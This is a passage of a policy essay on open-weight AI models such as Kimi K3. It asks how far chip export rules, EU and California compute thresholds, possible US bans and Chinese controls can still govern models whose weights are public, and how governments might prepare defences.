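A release takes some power away from the developer, which can no longer cut off people who run the model themselves. A free model four to ten months behind the best AI would limit how long a single company or government could exploit each new ability if it had the best AI to itself.

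But people need chips to turn a model into economic or military power. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. If every country ran the same free model on all its chips, the United States would still run about five times as many copies as China, and about seven and a half times as many as all the remaining countries together. The countries with the most chips might even gain the most from a free model, because they can use it on the largest scale.

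Cheaper inference doesn't remove this problem. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but Gomes points out that a country able to run somebody else's model cheaply hasn't learned to train its own. It still depends on a foreign developer for the next model. Open release also does little to reduce Amodei's greatest fear, since an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and police.

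K3 is closer to a gift than to a commons, because its users have no say in what Moonshot does next. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes a resource that anyone may take from a commons, which a community governs together. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. Those that lasted tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, and most users could help change those rules. People who download K3 can alter their own copies, but they can't vote on what Moonshot leaves out of the training data, how it tests the next model or whether it publishes the weights.

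The signatories of the July letter seem to recognise that weights alone are not enough, since they also ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. These measures would enable more people to build models than releasing another free model would.

Groups have trained models together before. Researchers in the BigScience project used publicly funded supercomputers to train large language models, which they released under an open licence. Doing the same at K3's scale would cost much more. If ten governments split the estimated $140 million to $510 million of R&D compute equally, each would pay $14 million to $51 million, plus its share of salaries. They would probably still be behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but they could decide together what to train, how to test it and whether to release it.

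## Which rules still work once weights can be downloaded?

No government can recall a copy of Kimi K3 that somebody has already downloaded. Governments can still slow the next open release by restricting chips, and they can regulate most commercial use through hosts and large companies. Testing requirements help only if developers must meet them before releasing the weights. The European Union and California both have such requirements, but they use training compute to determine which models are covered, and most open-weight models appear to fall below their thresholds.

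| Where the rule acts | Who has to comply | What it can still reach after a release |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip sellers and data centres | The next training run, and anyone who wants to run thousands of copies |
| Training run | The developer | The developer's later models, and very large further training by others |
| Publication | The developer | Later releases and the developer's own service |
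| Host | Cloud and inference companies | Copies that the public uses through a service |
| User | Businesses and individuals | Open commercial use, and crimes that the police can trace |

### The American rule on renting chips

For years, Chinese companies could rent American chips that they could not legally import. In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, advised that selling computing power over a network fell outside its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a company in Beijing use them remotely.

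A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For Nvidia's H100:

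1. 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip
2. 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

K3's main training run took an estimated 14 million to 28 million GPU-hours, so 760 such chips would need between two and just over four years to finish it. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group. A developer might still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. That would be adequate for serving customers but is poorly suited to a large pre-training run.

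Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chip purchases. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the US. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

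The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At $6.90 per GPU-hour, a long-term rental price for a B300, $150 million would buy about 22 million hours. K3's main training run needed a similar number of hours on much slower chips, so the deal could have paid for a considerably larger model.

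### How much later the next models would come

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

By one estimate, K3 was 5 months behind the best closed models on the day its weights came out. If every new Kimi model starts that far behind and a new one comes out every 6 months, the newest Kimi would be 8 months behind on average and 11 months behind just before the next release. With 12 months between releases, it would be 11 months behind on average and 17 just before the next release. Other developers' models would fill some of the gap, though the rule affects most of them too. If Moonshot had fewer chips, its models might also be further behind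 on release day.

Z.ai has also delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay and that the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai launched GLM-5.4, which uses an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Researchers at DeepSeek reportedly estimated that their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they could no longer use distillation at all.

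Chip controls and restrictions on distillation support each other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Anthropic has made distillation harder. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), one of the company's new measures prevents customers from editing a conversation's history to get at the model's reasoning.

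None of this affects models that are already public. The chip rule depends on where the company using the computing power has its headquarters, not on who trained the model, so American and Indian hosts can still serve K3, and anyone with a private copy is unaffected. The rule could encourage Chinese developers to keep publishing weights, since a company short of chips gains more when others run its models.

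### Can Huawei make up the difference?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies could remotely use about a million H100s' worth of computing power abroad. If the rule cut off all of it, Huawei would need almost 14 months of production to replace it, and it already has customers for its chips. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, and inference for popular apps is taking chips away from training.

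A single training run needs far less. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s could finish K3's main run in two to four months, and building it would use about 1% of Huawei's output for the year. On paper, Moonshot could therefore train another K3 on Chinese chips, but making them work well is harder. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has done post-training for V4-Pro on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training in general.

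The best counterexample is LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that the delivery company Meituan says it trained from scratch on Chinese chips. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* gives the number of chips as 50,000 and attributes that figure to the company. But the newsletter article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that Meituan's official material names neither the chip nor the total, and traces the figure to Chinese media and guesswork. Either way, American controls evidently did not prevent the training run. The finished model also runs on ordinary GPUs, according to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* download page, so people outside China don't need Chinese hardware to use it.

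Chinese developers may also be able to import some American chips legally. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case (BIS, 2026). The effect of the November rule therefore depends partly on how many of those licences the American government grants.

The rule will probably delay open releases but not stop them. It should hurt experiments more than final training runs, because a developer that has to choose will save its best chips for the final run. The harm to experiments could make later models worse in ways that take a year or two to show.

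### Europe's threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer, EU or foreign, that offers a model in the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (partly by attacking it), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose one despite exceeding the threshold.

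The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its ordinary duties, such as supplying technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

K3's estimated compute is 1.25 to 2.5 times the threshold, so it should count as a systemic-risk model. Even if it didn't, it would probably miss the exemption. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Moonshot requires one from large hosts.

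The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If Moonshot received such an order for K3, it could close its European service and take down its download page, but people would keep the copies they had. The duty to report incidents is also less effective for an open-weight model, because the developer can't see what happens on private machines.

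People who modify a model take on the developer's duties only if they do a great deal of further training. The guidelines set the line at one third of the compute used for the original model. If that figure is unknown and the original poses a systemic risk, the line is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rental price and utilisation used for K3's training cost, this would cost:

1. 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour ≈ 3.7 million GPU-hours
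2. 3.7 million × $2.25 ≈ $8.4 million

A law firm's supplier that adapts K3 to legal work may well stay below that threshold, and it would be excessive to treat every such company as a frontier developer. But removing K3's safety training would cost roughly $4,200, about 1/2,000 of the threshold. The cheapest modification is also among the most dangerous, and compute is a poor way to detect it. Europe has to rely on other laws to reach the person who does it, including criminal law and the Act's bans on particular uses of AI.

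### California's threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost these larger developers up to $1 million.

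The law requires disclosure, and it leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer. The framework has to describe how a company secures its *unreleased* weights, which acknowledges that it may release others. (In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so SB 53 may not last in its present form.)

The table compares both thresholds with estimates of training compute, some of them speculative.

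| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of EU threshold | Multiple of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1.25–2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25–2.5 | 0.13–0.25 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 50 | 5 |

K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach California's threshold, at least four times what Moonshot plausibly used. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has fewer active parameters, would have needed nearly 400 trillion.

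### Why capable models fall below a compute line

A fixed threshold covers less each year. If better methods make a given ability three times cheaper to train each year, a developer could match a model trained on 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the upper estimate for K3, without crossing the European threshold after

ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.83 years, or 10 months.

For GPT-5 the wait would be about 21 months. Neither calculation includes distillation, which could shorten the wait. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a developer could already make a model like K3 with about 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

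Counting the computing power that goes into the copied answers wouldn't change much. Suppose MiniMax's reported exchanges with Claude produced 130 billion tokens, and the Claude model had 100 billion active parameters. (Anthropic doesn't publish the real number.) Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token:

2 × 100 billion × 130 billion = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is 0.3% of the European threshold. The large expense was training Claude, and neither law adds that to the copier's total.

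A regulator who looked mainly at the size of the pre-training run would also have missed GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability, which came from post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also more harmless ones. It might be better to use compute as an easy first filter, then test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The AI Act partly allows this, since the Commission can designate a model based on its abilities. With open-weight models, though, regulators have little time to act before the weights are published. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launch, so an official who waited for the launch had only those days to test the model, make a decision and persuade a company in Beijing to delay releasing the weights.

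### What Washington considered and what it did

American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models for most of 2026. One option is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. By June a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

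K3 revived the discussion in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes officials considering cybersecurity warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchases as alternatives to a ban. It adds that listing a laboratory would effectively block American access to its technology. Such a block seems most plausible for paid arrangements, such as a host's contract with Moonshot, because downloading a public file supplies nothing to the company that made it.

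In August the White House showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities but leaves out American open-weight models, according to people cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It might later cover open-weight models if they made a breakthrough. The White House didn't plan to publish the text, so outsiders can't check the details.

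On safety grounds, it would make more sense to exempt closed models than open-weight ones, because OpenAI can still correct a closed model after a bad test result, while Meta can't recall weights it has published. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since officials want American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones and may not want to slow them down. Officials may also have exempted open-weight models because the models best at hacking were closed.

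By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for instance, would have to state on its website that its customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

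The chip rule was the main decision of the autumn, and American companies could still download and use Chinese models. BIS also used the rule to abolish a January 2025 export control on model weights. That control would not have stopped these downloads, because BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied it only to certain closed-weight models.

The government has had more success with closed models. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, officials took a larger part in deciding which organisations could use new models, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Officials can pressure OpenAI in this way because it runs its models itself and does business in the United States.

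### What a ban could still achieve

Banning K3 now would mean banning a file that people can pass to one another on a hard drive. The police could find some copies by chance or during other investigations, but they could not search every server.

Anyone enforcing a ban on Chinese models would also have to recognise a model after someone had altered it. The ban would need to define whether derived models such as Cursor's Composer 2 count as Chinese, and inspectors would need a reliable way to test for a Chinese model in a product whose maker denied using one.

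A ban on commercial use would be easier to enforce. Hosts advertise what they sell, and large companies have lawyers and auditors and would mostly obey. Such a ban could:

- cut the income Moonshot gets from American hosts, and so the money for its next model
- move customers to American open-weight models such as Muse Spark Open
- keep models that officials distrust out of government systems and power grids

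A ban would do little about crime, because a ransomware crew could keep a private copy of the weights or use a host in another country. If the ban covered security work, it could even help the crew by denying its victims the kind of help that Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2. Officials would therefore need to exempt defensive work, and small companies without lawyers might not dare to rely on the exemption.

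A disclosure rule would be less burdensome but also less effective. It would put pressure on well-known brands like Airbnb, but a company that lied would be hard to catch. Neither measure would apply to users in other countries, though governments there could adopt their own.

### What Beijing could do

China's government has more influence than any other over the supply of strong open-weight models, because four of the five main publishers are Chinese. So far it has encouraged them to publish.

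China's existing rules concentrate on services. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion. These checks focus heavily on political content. The measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public in China, and they don't require a developer to get approval before posting weights for foreigners to download. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and the framework for tiered release that it helped write were voluntary.

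A general AI law could change this. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but China still has none. The important detail for the rest of the world will be whether the law requires a separate review for publishing weights.

Beijing could also act without a new law. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. It could add the weights of advanced models to that list. It might do so to keep an advantage if Chinese models took the lead, or for safety if one of them helped someone attack Chinese networks. This would delay open releases more than the American chip rule, because developers would already have a finished model but no permission to publish it.

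### Preparing for the weights to arrive

Another policy is to assume that each dangerous ability will become freely available and to prepare before it does. When a closed model first shows such an ability, a government would take this as a warning that open-weight models may have it within months. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking.

How much that helps depends on how fast people fix their systems. Suppose people update half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, which is slow for a browser. About 6% would still be vulnerable after four months, and less than 1% after seven. Updating half of the old equipment in hospitals and factories might take six months. At that rate, 63% of it would still be vulnerable after four months and 45% after seven.

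Delaying Chinese releases by three more months would reduce that 45% to 31%. A delay helps much less if nobody uses the time to fix anything, so export controls and defensive spending work better together than either does alone.

Selected defenders already get early access to the strongest closed models, and in July the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. Governments could extend these schemes to the organisations that update slowest, which often lack the staff to act on a long list of flaws. They could also pay for replacement equipment, since some old machines can't run the new software.

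Biological threats need different preparations, because immunity can't be distributed as quickly as a software update. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against known dangerous ones and verify who is buying it. These checks work whether or not the customer's AI model had safeguards, but they miss people who can make the DNA themselves. Governments can also stockpile protective masks and improve ventilation before anyone knows which germ to expect. Vaccine factories and air filters take years to build, so four to seven months' warning is not enough.
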